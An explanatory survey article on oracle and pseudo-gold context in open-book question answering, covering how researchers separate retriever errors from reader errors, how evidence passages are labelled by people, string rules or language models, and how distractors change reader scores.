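# Oracle and pseudo-gold context in open-book question answering

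## Why would anyone hand a question-answering system the right passage?

Oracle context is text that researchers give a question-answering model because it contains the evidence for the answer, regardless of whether a search would have found it. They use it to find out which part of a system causes its wrong answers. Most systems that answer from documents have two parts. A retriever selects passages from a collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's files. A reader, now usually a large language model, receives the question and those passages and produces the answer. Some papers call the reader the generator and the whole system retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A gold passage is one that a human annotator has marked as containing the evidence. Pseudo-gold passages are the ones an automatic rule selects, usually because they contain the answer string.

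The terms "open-book" and "closed-book" come from school exams. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared a system that can search an outside collection to a student in an open-book exam. They trained T5, a Google language model, for the closed-book version, in which the model receives only the question. Its correct answers must come from parametric knowledge, meaning what the model's weights retain from training. Roberts and colleagues also pointed out that reading comprehension, the older task of answering from a paragraph supplied with the question, is open-book question answering with the searching already done.

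A closed-book model computes P(answer | question), the probability of an answer given the question, and an open-book reader computes P(answer | question, context). *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022) writes both as a product over the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each predicted from the question, the preceding tokens and, in the open-book case, the context. In the open-book design, the retriever affects the answer only through the context, so an experimenter can replace the retriever with something else.

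Retrieval and reading are harder to separate in some systems. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) describes a system that adds the retriever's score for a passage to the reader's score for an answer in it, and outputs the answer with the highest total. Supplying a single passage removes the retriever's influence on this choice, because every candidate answer gets the same retriever score. With several passages, the retriever's scores still help determine the answer.

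### One wrong answer, two possible faults

In an invented example, a system is asked who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery. The document collection contains the sentence "Marta Quill designed the Port Ellery lighthouse, which Jonas Reed built in 1884," but the system answers "Jonas Reed".

Perhaps the retriever returned a page about Reed's building firm that mentions the lighthouse but never Quill, so no reader could have found the name in its input. Or perhaps the retriever returned the right sentence and the reader took the wrong name from it. Both failures produce the same answer and a score of zero, but fixing the first requires a better retriever and fixing the second requires a better reader. Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model that learned about Quill in training could answer correctly even when given the page about Reed's firm.

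End-to-end accuracy, even averaged over many questions, is not enough to tell whether a system's errors come from its retriever or its reader. Suppose two systems each answer 60% of questions correctly, and neither has any useful parametric knowledge. System A's retriever finds the needed passage for 60% of questions, and its reader always answers correctly when it has that passage. System B's retriever always finds the passage, but its reader misreads it 40% of the time. If both readers receive the right passage every time, A's accuracy rises to 100% while B's stays at 60%.

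Real errors show the same mixture. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method in which the model chooses which paragraphs to read. Of 6,000 answers, 2,758 failed the automatic scoring. In 1,510 of those cases the model had read every paragraph labelled as necessary, and in the other 1,248 it had missed at least one. The balance also varies between question sets. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, made 457 errors on HotpotQA and 398 on 2Wiki. Both contain multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts, usually from different passages. The share of errors with missing evidence, which these totals don't show, was 37% on HotpotQA and under 8% on 2Wiki.

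Larger systems can fail in more places. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a search tool ranks the correct piece of code twelfth, a program passes only the first ten results to the model, and the model invents what it was not shown. Ranking, truncation and generation all contribute to the failure.

### Replacing the retriever's output

In an oracle test, the experimenter replaces the retriever's output with context that contains the evidence, keeps the reader, prompt and scoring the same, and measures the change in score. If a wrong answer becomes right, the retriever probably failed to deliver the evidence. If the answer stays wrong, the reader is the more likely cause. Jiang and colleagues, who call a reader tested this way an "oracle-book" model, write that failure can then "mainly" be attributed to the generator. The qualification is needed because the passage,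 the question or the reference answer may also be at fault.

Comparing scores on gold and retrieved passages is reliable only if everything else stays the same. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about long documents, used the same software, prompt and image resolution for gold pages and retrieved pages. It then checked the comparison on chart questions with only one page to retrieve, where the model gets the same input in both conditions. The difference in score disappeared, as it should if nothing else had changed.

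Another worry is that the reader might benefit from any extra text on the right topic. *Tessera* (2026), a study of retrieval from web pages, includes a control in which the reader gets an arbitrary chunk of similar length from the same page as the evidence. Overall, this chunk left accuracy at the baseline level. Accuracy was 16.7 to 50.3 points higher with the chunk containing the evidence than with the arbitrary one, depending on the dataset. This is good reason to attribute the gain to the evidence itself.

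Some published comparisons change more than one variable. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the oracle condition gives the model every gold article plus 20 distractors (passages that do not support the answer), while the retriever searches all 609 articles in the corpus. The paper includes a caveat that the document pools do not match. The comparison still measures the full drop in performance from having to search, but it cannot show that long inputs are better than retrieved ones when both draw on the same documents.

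Where the substitution happens in the system also matters. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested agents that search and then decide which results to open. Placing a gold page in the first list of results did little, because the agents seldom opened a source with the decisive evidence. Putting a decisive passage directly into the input changed accuracy for both agents tested. An experimenter who had only added the page to the results might have concluded that the evidence did not help the agents, when they had mostly not opened it.

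### The scores

Two answer scores recur throughout this literature, and both come from *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is identical to one of the reference answers after normalisation, which removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and in common practice capital letters too. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints:

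F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If a question has several references, the best match counts, and the dataset's score is the average over questions. Take the answer "monsoon trough" against the reference "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Scoring ignores "the", so the answer has two words, the reference has four and they share two, which gives an F1 of 4/6, or about 0.67. Mismatches like this one are the main reason that people scored only 77.0% on exact match, against 86.8% on F1, when the SQuAD team tested them.

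Exact match underestimates models even more when they write answers in their own words. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 closed-book answers that exact match had marked wrong, and judged that only 62% were actually wrong. Of the rest, 20 differed from the reference in phrasing, another 20 were acceptable answers the annotators had not listed, and 17 belonged to questions that no one could answer without knowing the date or article they referred to.

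Many researchers therefore add a second language model as a judge. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used both exact match and a judge to score a model of 2.2 billion parameters on SQuAD questions. By exact match, the model got 16.7% without a passage and 72.1% with the original paragraph. By the judge, it got 22.8% and 77.9%. Changing the scorer moved each score by about six points, but the gain from adding the paragraph stayed at roughly 55 points. So the difference between two conditions can depend less on the choice of scorer than either score does, provided the scorer errs about equally in both conditions.

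The retriever is measured separately, usually by recall at k, the share of questions for which the needed passage is among the first k retrieved. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, retrieved five Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 questions and found no gold page among them for 933, which makes recall at 5 about 61%. Papers define "needed" differently. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) counts any passage that contains the answer's words, a looser test than a human annotator's. When a question needs several passages, finding at least one is much easier than finding all of them, so anyone reporting recall should say which they counted.

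Comparing the conditions gives the three scores on which the rest of the subject depends. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) measured all three on the same questions and drew both the oracle and the retrieved passages from the same collection of 500,000 Wikipedia passages. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a compressed small model far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and are calculated from Pandey's separate results for questions the model could and could not answer unaided.

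| Score | What the reader sees | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score, C | the question alone | 18.5% |
| Retrieved-context score, R | the question and what a real retriever returned | about 15.5% |
| Oracle score, O | the question and the oracle context | about 22.7% |

The oracle gap, O − R, is about 7 points here. The model still gets about 77% of questions wrong with the answer in its input (the residual error, 1 − O), so perfect retrieval would have helped it little. R is even lower than C, because the added passages led the model to get many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them.

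R is the score that reflects a system in use, as *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) stresses, because retrieval and reading errors compound in it. C is needed because a model may answer an open-book question correctly without using the passages. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) makes this point about SQuAD and HotpotQA, where accuracy with a passage does not by itself show that the answer came from it.

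### DrQA: one paragraph or all of Wikipedia

The division into retriever and reader became standard with DrQA, described in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017). Its retriever compared the words and word pairs of the question with those of about five million Wikipedia articles, giving rarer terms more weight, and returned five articles. Its reader, a recurrent neural network, scored every position in every paragraph of those articles as a possible start or end of the answer and output the best-scoring stretch of text.

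The reader scored 69.5% exact match on SQuAD when given the paragraph the annotator had used, but the system scored only 27.1% when it had to search all of Wikipedia. This 42.4-point difference would now be called an oracle gap.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the retriever caused only part of the drop, although *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) attributes it largely to retrieval errors. The answer string appeared somewhere in the five retrieved articles for 77.8% of the questions, which Chen and colleagues considered fairly good. When they gave the reader the correct article but not the correct paragraph, it scored 49.4%, so about 20 of the 42 points were lost before the retriever played any part. They took this as a sign that many false answers came from other sentences on the same topic. The reader had trained on paragraphs one at a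 time and never learned to weigh one against another, which they listed among the things to fix.

They also attributed a large part of the drop to the questions. SQuAD's annotators wrote each question while looking at a particular paragraph, so some questions become ambiguous without it. O − R includes the resulting errors, although neither component caused them. Lee and colleagues later urged researchers to stop using SQuAD for open-domain work for another reason. Its roughly 100,000 questions come from only 536 articles, which distorts retriever training.

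The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chen and colleagues used a reader without some of the original's linguistic features for the full-Wikipedia runs. Leaving out one group of those features lowered F1 by 0.8 points on single paragraphs, so the change can hardly explain much of the 42-point drop.

The gap also came from the 2017 system rather than the task. A year later, *Weaver* (2018) reported 39.5% for an improved version of DrQA on the same full-Wikipedia test. Lee and colleagues list results for another system, BERTserini, whose score doubled from 19.1% to 38.6% when it retrieved 100 separate paragraphs instead of five whole articles. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) found that a more accurate retriever typically led to better final answers, but that finding doesn't show how much of a given system's shortfall is due to its retriever.

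### OpenBookQA: one fact, then two

In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) used oracle context on questions that can't be answered from a single passage. Their dataset, OpenBookQA, has 5,957 multiple-choice questions with four options each and a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts. A crowd worker received one core fact from the book, thought of an everyday fact to combine with it, and wrote a question that needed both. For example, working out that a steel spoon lets more heat through than a pair of jeans requires the core fact that metal conducts heat and the everyday fact that steel is a metal.

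Finding the everyday fact is a hard retrieval problem, so the researchers got round it by handing over the facts. These are the test scores, averaged over five training runs:

| What the model received besides the question and options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (best simple trained models) | 50.2% |
| The core fact | 55.8% |
| The core fact and facts retrieved from WordNet, a database of word meanings | 56.3% |
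| The core fact and facts retrieved from ConceptNet, a network of everyday knowledge | 53.7% |
| The core fact and the question writer's second fact | 76.9% |
| Human accuracy, for comparison | about 92% |

The score in the top row reflects quirks of the answer options more than knowledge of science. Guessing gives 25%, but a model that saw the options without the question reached 49.6%. The scores for the core fact alone and the two versions with retrieved facts differ by about as much as scores vary between training runs (one to two points), so they are weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that WordNet helped the model or that ConceptNet distracted it. The 21-point gain from adding the writer's second fact is far too large to be due to chance.

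Mihaylov and colleagues concluded that both retrieval and reasoning were difficult. The jump in accuracy showed that better retrieval of everyday knowledge should help. They attributed the remaining 15-point gap below human accuracy partly to flaws in the second facts and partly to the reasoning needed to combine two facts. The experiment cannot separate those causes, though individual errors can be informative. Asked for an example of data collection, and given the fact that interviews are used to collect data, the model chose deleting case files from a computer over "speaking with a witness", with a confidence above 99%.

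The second facts could also make the task too easy. One question asks what to call frilled sharks and angler fish, which live far below the surface. The right option is "deep sea animals", and the writer's second fact reads "Examples of deep sea animals are angler fish and frilled sharks." An ordinary knowledge source will rarely contain a sentence that fits the question so closely, so a better retriever could probably have added fewer than 21 points. Other second facts were incomplete or barely related to their questions, and the authors warned against treating the collection as gold.

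## How is a right passage found when nobody has marked one?

Mihaylov and colleagues could provide the right fact for every OpenBookQA question because each question was written from one. Most question-answering datasets record only questions and answers, so anyone who wants an oracle score has to find the evidence first. People can read documents and mark it, but this is slow and expensive. Cheaper methods replace some of that reading with a guess about which passage supports the answer. When the guess is wrong, the reader model gets a passage that doesn't support the answer, and the test counts the labelling error as a reading error.

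### Passages that people marked

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) started from questions people typed into Google Search. An annotator received a question and one Wikipedia page from the top five search results. If the page held an answer, the annotator marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer, such as a name. The long answer serves as the gold passage.

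Human annotators also make mistakes. According to Google's page for its Natural Questions dataset, each of the 307,000 training questions has only one annotation, and the human upper bound for choosing the long answer is 87% F1. VentureBeat's *Google releases dataset to train more sophisticated question answering systems* reports an annotation accuracy of 90%, citing two of the dataset's creators. An oracle test on this data will therefore include some failures that no reader could avoid.

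The annotators also saw the whole page, but a reader given one paragraph does not. A paragraph that begins "The second season premiered in June" is evidence only to someone who knows which series the page is about. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, found gold passages of this kind when they tested re-rankers, models that reorder retrieved passages. When they added the page title to every passage, one re-ranker put a gold passage first for 78% of Natural Questions queries, up from 68%. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested on these queries, stayed at 85%. Hagström, Nie and colleagues measured ranking rather than answering, but a missing title probably lowers oracle scores too, and titles are easy to include.

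A gold passage can also fail to match any passage in the collection being searched. For *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words and searched for the block matching each gold paragraph. They discarded the question if they found no match, which could happen because their copy of Wikipedia was a different version or had been processed differently. This left 58,880 of the 79,168 Natural Questions training questions. The processing had removed tables and lists, so the discarded questions probably included those with answers there.

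In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the individual sentences needed for each answer, known as supporting facts. *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset as having about 112,000 questions, each with ten paragraphs, of which two are positive. On average, a question has 2.38 supporting facts, and its positive paragraphs together have 6.45 sentences. A tester can supply the two paragraphs or only the marked sentences. Scores from the two kinds of context aren't comparable, because a model given only the marked sentences doesn't have to find them in the paragraphs.

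Sentence-level marks matter because the answer and some of the evidence for it can be in different places. In an example from Lee, Hwang and colleagues, the question is which country got independence when World War II ended. A passage includes the fact that Korea got independence in 1945, but not the other fact needed to support the answer, that the war ended that year.

### The answer-string rule

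The usual substitute for annotation is to search for the answer itself. Karpukhin and colleagues needed one relevant passage per question to train DPR, their dense retriever, which turns questions and passages into vectors and returns the passages closest to the question. Three of their datasets had only questions and answers. For these they ranked passages with BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, and applied a simple rule:

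1. Rank the collection for the question and keep the first 100 passages, p₁ to p₁₀₀.
2. Starting from p₁, check whether the passage contains an accepted answer as a string.
3. Take the first passage that does as the pseudo-gold passage, and stop.
4. If none of the 100 does, discard the question.

The pseudo-gold passage is the highest-ranked of the top 100 passages that contains the answer, or pⱼ, where j = min{i ≤ 100 : pᵢ contains the answer}. No step checks whether the passage answers the question. The ranking is the only safeguard, since a passage that contains the answer is more likely to be on the right subject if it also matches the question well.

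Passages chosen by this rule are nearly as good as human labels for training a retriever. Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR on Natural Questions twice, once with gold passages and once with passages chosen by the rule, this time searching with the question and answer together. DPR found a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.1% of development questions when trained on gold passages and 77.1% when trained on the others.

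That result doesn't carry over to oracle tests. A bad passage in training is outweighed by tens of thousands of other examples, most of them good, but in an oracle test it leaves the reader without evidence on a question that counts fully toward the score. The comparison also scored both retrievers by whether their passages contained the answer, so passages that contained it only by coincidence counted as successes.

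Jiang and colleagues adapted the rule for testing readers on multi-hop questions. They split each question into two single-hop questions with known answers and built the context in five steps:

1. Retrieve 100 passages for each single-hop question with DPR.
2. Take the first passage that contains that question's answer.
3. Add the first passage that does not contain it, as a distractor.
4. Put the two in random order, so that position gives nothing away.
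5. For the multi-hop question, join the contexts of both hops, which makes four passages.

They added the distractor because pseudo-gold passages alone might make the task too easy, and they kept the contexts fixed for all their experiments.

One of their questions asks on which continent Limonese Creole is spoken. The first hop asks for the country, Costa Rica, and the second asks which continent Costa Rica is in. Searching with the second hop requires the answer to the first, so the recipe can supply evidence that a retriever given just the original question might never find. An oracle is supposed to supply such evidence, but this means the oracle gap on multi-hop questions includes the difficulty of working out what to search for.

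The answer to the second hop is "North America". Suppose the search returned these invented passages:

| Rank | Passage | Contains "North America"? | Supports the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Costa Rica borders Nicaragua and Panama and has coasts on the Pacific and the Caribbean. | No | No |
| 2 | Costa Rica's coffee growers sell most of their crop to buyers in North America. | Yes | No |
| 3 | Costa Rica is a country in the southern part of North America. | Yes | Yes |

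The recipe takes passage 2 as pseudo-gold and passage 1 as the distractor, and stops before reaching passage 3. A reader that correctly replies that the text doesn't name Costa Rica's continent scores zero, while one that answers "North America" scores a point, though it may have recalled the answer from memory or copied the only continent the text mentions.

Retrieved passages often contain the answer to a question without giving evidence for it. Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021), in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, inspected 20 Natural Questions training questions for which at least one of DPR's top three passages contained the answer. In 30% of them, the passages with the answer gave no evidence for it. One question asks who is in charge of enforcing the Pendleton Act of 1883. The answer, the United States Civil Service Commission, appears in a passage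 only because the Act's author later chaired the commission. Another asks who plays Skyler in the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*, and the passages with the answer list the actress in the cast without mentioning her role.

Six cases out of 20 is weak evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. *Retrieval Data Augmentation Informed by Downstream Question Answering Performance* (Ferguson, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) checked the rule on another dataset and found it wrong for 23% of questions whose answers were spans of text. A reasonable guess is therefore that the rule is wrong for about a quarter of questions of these kinds. The error rate should be higher for short, common answers, such as years and countries, because they appear in so many passages.

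### Letting a reader choose the evidence

String matching doesn't work when the answer is "yes" or a number the reader has to calculate. An alternative is to choose the text that helps a trained reader reach the known answer.

Asai and colleagues ran a reader model on ten retrieved passages, then reran it with each passage left out in turn. A passage counted as evidence if the reader failed only when that passage was missing. This test misses evidence that appears in more than one passage, because removing one copy changes nothing, and evidence for answers the reader has memorised. They therefore used the results, along with human labels from Natural Questions, to train a separate model that takes the question, the correct answer and a passage, and labels the passage as evidence or not.

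Lee, Hwang and colleagues worked with sentences and measured the effect of adding each one as well as removing it. Their method starts with E, the sentence that contains the answer, and scores every other sentence S in the full text D by

[P(answer | question, E + S) − P(answer | question, E)] + [P(answer | question, D) − P(answer | question, D without E and S)]

The first bracket is the rise in the reader's confidence when S is added to the chosen sentences, E. The second is the fall in its confidence when S and E are removed from the full text. The highest-scoring sentence joins E, and the process repeats until no sentence has a positive score or five rounds have run. On HotpotQA, the chosen sentences included 87% of those that human annotators had marked.

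Ferguson and colleagues searched more widely. They trained a reader on the annotated contexts of two datasets. IIRC has questions about a paragraph that also need information from linked pages, and QASC has multiple-choice questions that combine two facts from a collection of 17 million. Then they looked for other sets of facts, c, that made the correct answer, a, as likely as possible:

ĉ = argmax P(a | question, c)

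Choosing the passage that makes the correct answer most likely is the same as minimising the reader's loss, the quantity that training reduces. A reader that has memorised a question from training would give the answer a high probability whatever the context, so ten readers were each trained on 90% of the data and each labelled only the 10% it had not seen.

The table collects manual checks of these methods. Ferguson and colleagues checked 100 questions each from IIRC and QASC. For Natural Questions, Asai and colleagues reported 70% for the answer-string rule and 95% for their own labeller, both from their own checks.

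| How the passage was chosen | Questions | Share that supported the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top keyword result for question plus answer | IIRC; QASC | 38%; 41% |
| Answer-string rule | Natural Questions (20 questions) | 70% |
| Answer-string rule | IIRC, answers that are text spans | 77% |
| Lowest reader loss | The same IIRC questions | 97% |
| Lowest reader loss | All IIRC; all QASC | 91%; 84% |
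| Trained evidence labeller | Natural Questions | 95% |

The loss method was right for every yes/no question in the IIRC sample and for 78% of the numerical ones, but for only 50% of those that compare two things. To determine which of two plays was published first, the reader needed both dates, but the method picked evidence about only the correct play. The answer to another question, about how many championships a racing driver had won, is 10. A reader should get this by counting titles, but the method chose a sentence about finishing in the "top ten".

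Ferguson and colleagues wanted extra training data for retrievers, and an occasional bad match such as "top ten" does little harm there. The method has a more basic flaw as an oracle test, because it searches a collection for the text that makes a reader most likely to give the correct answer. A high score for that reader is then partly a result of how the text was chosen. Testing a different reader on the same text would help, though two readers trained on similar data may well rely on the same misleading hints.

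### Text written for the test

Experimenters can also generate the right passage themselves. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) generated passages from database entries made up of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a template turned the entry for an Indian politician into "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India." One template per relation yields thousands of passages with almost no labour, and the experimenter knows exactly which fact each one contains. They used the passages to test retrievers, but the passages could also serve as oracle context.

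A sentence written from the question and its answer tends to leak the answer by restating the question with the blank filled in, so the reader only has to copy it. The "deep sea animals" fact in OpenBookQA had this fault even though a person wrote it. As Avigad and colleagues point out, real passages are longer and noisier and may mention several people and relations. Oracle scores on text written for the question will therefore overestimate how well the reader handles real documents.

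A milder leak occurs when people write the question from the passage, as SQuAD's annotators did. Karpukhin and colleagues noted that SQuAD questions share many words with their paragraphs. They suggested this as one reason BM25 beat DPR on SQuAD (68.8% against 63.2% for the top 20 passages), although DPR did better on Natural Questions (78.4% against 59.1%). Shared words also help a reader find the sentence that holds the answer.

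### What the errors do to the oracle score

Coincidental matches usually lower it. If a share m of the oracle contexts lacks the evidence, and the reader's accuracy is a with evidence and b without it, then

measured O = (1 − m) × a + m × b

If a reader is right 90% of the time with real evidence and 40% of the time without it, and 30% of its contexts are coincidental matches, it scores 75%. Its error rate then appears to be 25%, when it would be 10% with real evidence throughout. The size of this gap depends on the reader's accuracy without real evidence, which is rarely zero because a coincidental match always contains the answer string. A reader that picked at random from the five names in the *Lab Rats* cast list would be right one time in five. If the reader could already answer the question without the passage, a bad passage would not lower its score, and the error in choosing that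 passage would stay hidden.

The number of coincidental matches that get through depends on the retriever, and dense retrievers are particularly prone to them. Avigad and colleagues tested eight dense retrievers on pairs of passages. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, the first passage read "Mukul Roy died in India", which has the expected answer but the wrong relation. The second read "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", which has the right relation but a different answer. A retriever that matched the relation in the question would always rank the second passage higher. DPR ranked the first higher in 36.6% of 1,000 cases, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest model tested, did so in 65.0%. DPR's rate ranged from about 1% for questions about native languages to 100% for questions about manufacturers.

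These rates apply only to cases where the model underlying the retriever already favoured the expected answer, and the preference tended to be stronger when the model favoured that answer more. Even with that limit, the preference weakens the one safeguard in the answer-string rule. "Mukul Roy died in India" would pass the string check, and a dense retriever may also rank it highly because it names India. This matters for Jiang and colleagues' recipe, which uses DPR to rank passages.

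Missed aliases have a less obvious effect. Suppose the top passage in the Costa Rica example had placed the country "on the North American continent". A program that matches whole words wouldn't find "North America" in it, so the recipe would use the passage as the distractor and accidentally give the reader good evidence. More often, a missed alias makes the rule choose a lower-ranked passage that words the answer exactly as the reference does. A reader that copies from that passage gets full marks on exact match. The same reader gets none if an ordinary retriever returns a passage that says "USA" when the reference says "United States". This raises the oracle score relative to the retrieved-context score. Such gaps in the answer lists are common. When Asai and colleagues reviewed 50 of a reader's errors on Natural Questions, they attributed 23 to faults in the annotation, such as missing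 aliases and ambiguous questions.

Some questions have no matching passage at all. Karpukhin and colleagues lost 23% of TriviaQA's training questions this way, 28% of WebQuestions' and 17% of CuratedTREC's. Jiang and colleagues describe no step for such questions in their methods section. In a test, dropping or keeping these questions can affect the score more than the choice of reader does. Suppose the rule finds a match for 750 of 1,000 questions, and the reader gets 80% of those right and 20% of the rest. The oracle score is 80% if the tester drops the unmatched questions and 65% if the tester keeps them with whatever passages ranked highest.

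Dropping questions that have no pseudo-gold passage also makes the oracle gap look smaller than it is if the retriever under test chose those passages. The comparison then keeps only questions for which that retriever put the answer string somewhere in its first 100 results, which excludes its worst failures. Searching with a different retriever, or with several, reduces the problem.

Valid passages that nobody marked have little direct effect on the oracle score, since the reader still has the marked one. But they are common. In the sample from Ferguson and colleagues, 70% of QASC questions had more than one sufficient set of facts, and most datasets mark only one. The first effect is that retrievers look worse than they are, because a count of gold documents treats a valid unmarked passage as a miss. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, ran four retrievers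 on 858 conversational questions and had a language model, phi-4, check whether the five retrieved documents supported the reference answer. Among the contexts with no gold document, phi-4 still found the answer in 28% for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. The strongest retriever missed every gold document for 18.4% of questions, but phi-4 found the answer missing from only 4.9% of its contexts.

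Distractors can contain unmarked evidence. For the second-strongest retriever, 41% of these overlooked answers were in documents that the dataset's creators had collected as misleading negatives for the same question. A tester who adds such a document as a distractor gives the reader a second copy of the evidence, which should raise the oracle score.

More careful annotation can avoid most errors in marking which passages are relevant. Annotators for *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for retrieving expert-level text and images, were told to look for similar questions and check each question's documents against the other questions. People who audited 120 highly ranked documents for its knowledge questions found none wrongly marked as relevant and 2.5% wrongly left unmarked.

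### Language models as annotators

Since that much expert reading is rarely affordable, researchers in 2026 often give the job to a language model. It reads the question, the reference answer and a passage, and decides whether the passage supports the answer. This can catch the coffee growers in the Costa Rica example, but only if the model doesn't rely on matching words. Avigad and colleagues used a model to label passages in part of their study, and warned it in the prompt that overlap with the answer string was not sufficient. An example from *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) shows why that warning is sensible. The search query was for the name of a baby nurse. A judge based on Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, gave 2 out of 3 to a passage explaining that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", which human assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, had graded 0.

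*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than random guessing on irrelevant documents because it accepted so many of them, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to be very strict. A lenient labeller accepts coincidental matches, which lowers the oracle score, while a strict one discards good evidence and some of the questions along with it.

Kochergin and Konovalov tested whether models accept contexts too readily by pairing each question with documents retrieved for a different conversation. Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 contexts and phi-4 accepted 4.1%, but four smaller models accepted between 7% and 31%. Kochergin and Konovalov also had a reader answer from contexts that phi-4 had accepted even though they lacked the gold documents. The reader got 62–67% right, compared with 23–30% for contexts phi-4 had rejected and 1% with no documents,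 so phi-4 was mostly detecting real evidence. It also rejected 59 of the 858 gold contexts, and Qwen3-14B rejected 56. Some of those rejections must be mistakes, but some of the rejected contexts may never have supported the answer, which would lower the score of any reader tested on them.

Agreement between labellers is only moderate on hard cases. It is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *ARHN* (2026) compared models with human assessors on 500 question-passage pairs in which its dataset treated the passage as irrelevant. Kappa was 0.31 for Qwen3-8B and rose with model size to 0.37 for Qwen3-32B. The sample was deliberately difficult, since each question had at least one passage that a model had already flagged as wrongly labelled. Kochergin and Konovalov compared phi-4 and Qwen3-14B with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and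 found kappas of 0.59 and 0.79, after excluding contexts that either labeller had called partly sufficient. Most published error rates come from models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably do better.

Even with a stronger labeller, using the same model to label the evidence and to read it is still a problem. If the model fails to recognise that a difficult passage supports the answer, it will reject the passage as a labeller, and it would probably have failed the question as a reader. Dropping such questions removes the cases that are hardest for the reader and raises its oracle score.

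## What should accompany the right passage in the test?

A tester who has found the evidence still has to decide what else to put in the reader's input. Papers use the word "oracle" for at least four kinds of input. For the invented question about who designed the Port Ellery lighthouse, they would be:

- the sentence naming Marta Quill as the designer, and nothing else
- that sentence and a few distractors, such as the page about Jonas Reed's building firm
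- that sentence among the passages a real retriever returned for the question
- that sentence somewhere in a long document, such as a full history of the town

If the test supplies only the right sentence, the reader just has to interpret it, which here means working out that Quill designed the lighthouse and Reed built it. If the test adds distractors, the reader must also choose between passages, because Reed's page names another person connected with the lighthouse. If the sentence is in a long document, the reader must first find it. Using a retriever's results also tests whether the reader can choose the right passage, with the competing passages it would encounter in use.

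The text that accompanies the right passage can change the score a great deal. DrQA's reader, for example, lost about 20 points when it received the whole correct article instead of just the annotator's paragraph, though both results are oracle scores.

Testing a reader with only the gold passage may be too easy to show how it would perform in a working system. The reader doesn't need to check whether the passage contains the answer, and for a "who" question it may only need to find a person's name. Working systems usually supply several passages, many of them without the answer. Even a retriever that always found the gold passage would return these others with it, so the gold-alone score tends to overestimate how well the reader would do with perfect recall.

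A good gold-alone score is also weak evidence of how a model handles bad passages. Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, distinguished the ability to use helpful context from the ability to ignore unhelpful context and rely on stored knowledge. They tested seven models with no passage, with gold context alone and with a distractor alone. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were clearly better than the open models at using gold context, particularly on the harder datasets. They were no better at ignoring distractors, and on common-knowledge questions they were even more easily misled. None of these conditions put gold and distracting passages in the same input, so the models never had to choose between them.

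### Adding a few distractors

Oh and Thorne (2023) made an early measurement of the effect of that choice in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*. Their reader was FiD, a 2020 model that encodes each passage separately and combines them only when it writes the answer. They gave it the gold passages for 2,539 Natural Questions questions, kept the questions it answered correctly, and added up to four more passages, some random and others top BM25 results that did not contain the answer. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong.

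| Passages added to the gold one | Random passages | BM25 results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 15.9% |

These changes depend on how closely the extra passages resemble the question. Position cannot explain them because FiD's output does not depend on the order of the passages, and length can't explain much because the random passages also made the input longer. Adding only the first BM25 passage lowered performance about half as much as adding all four.

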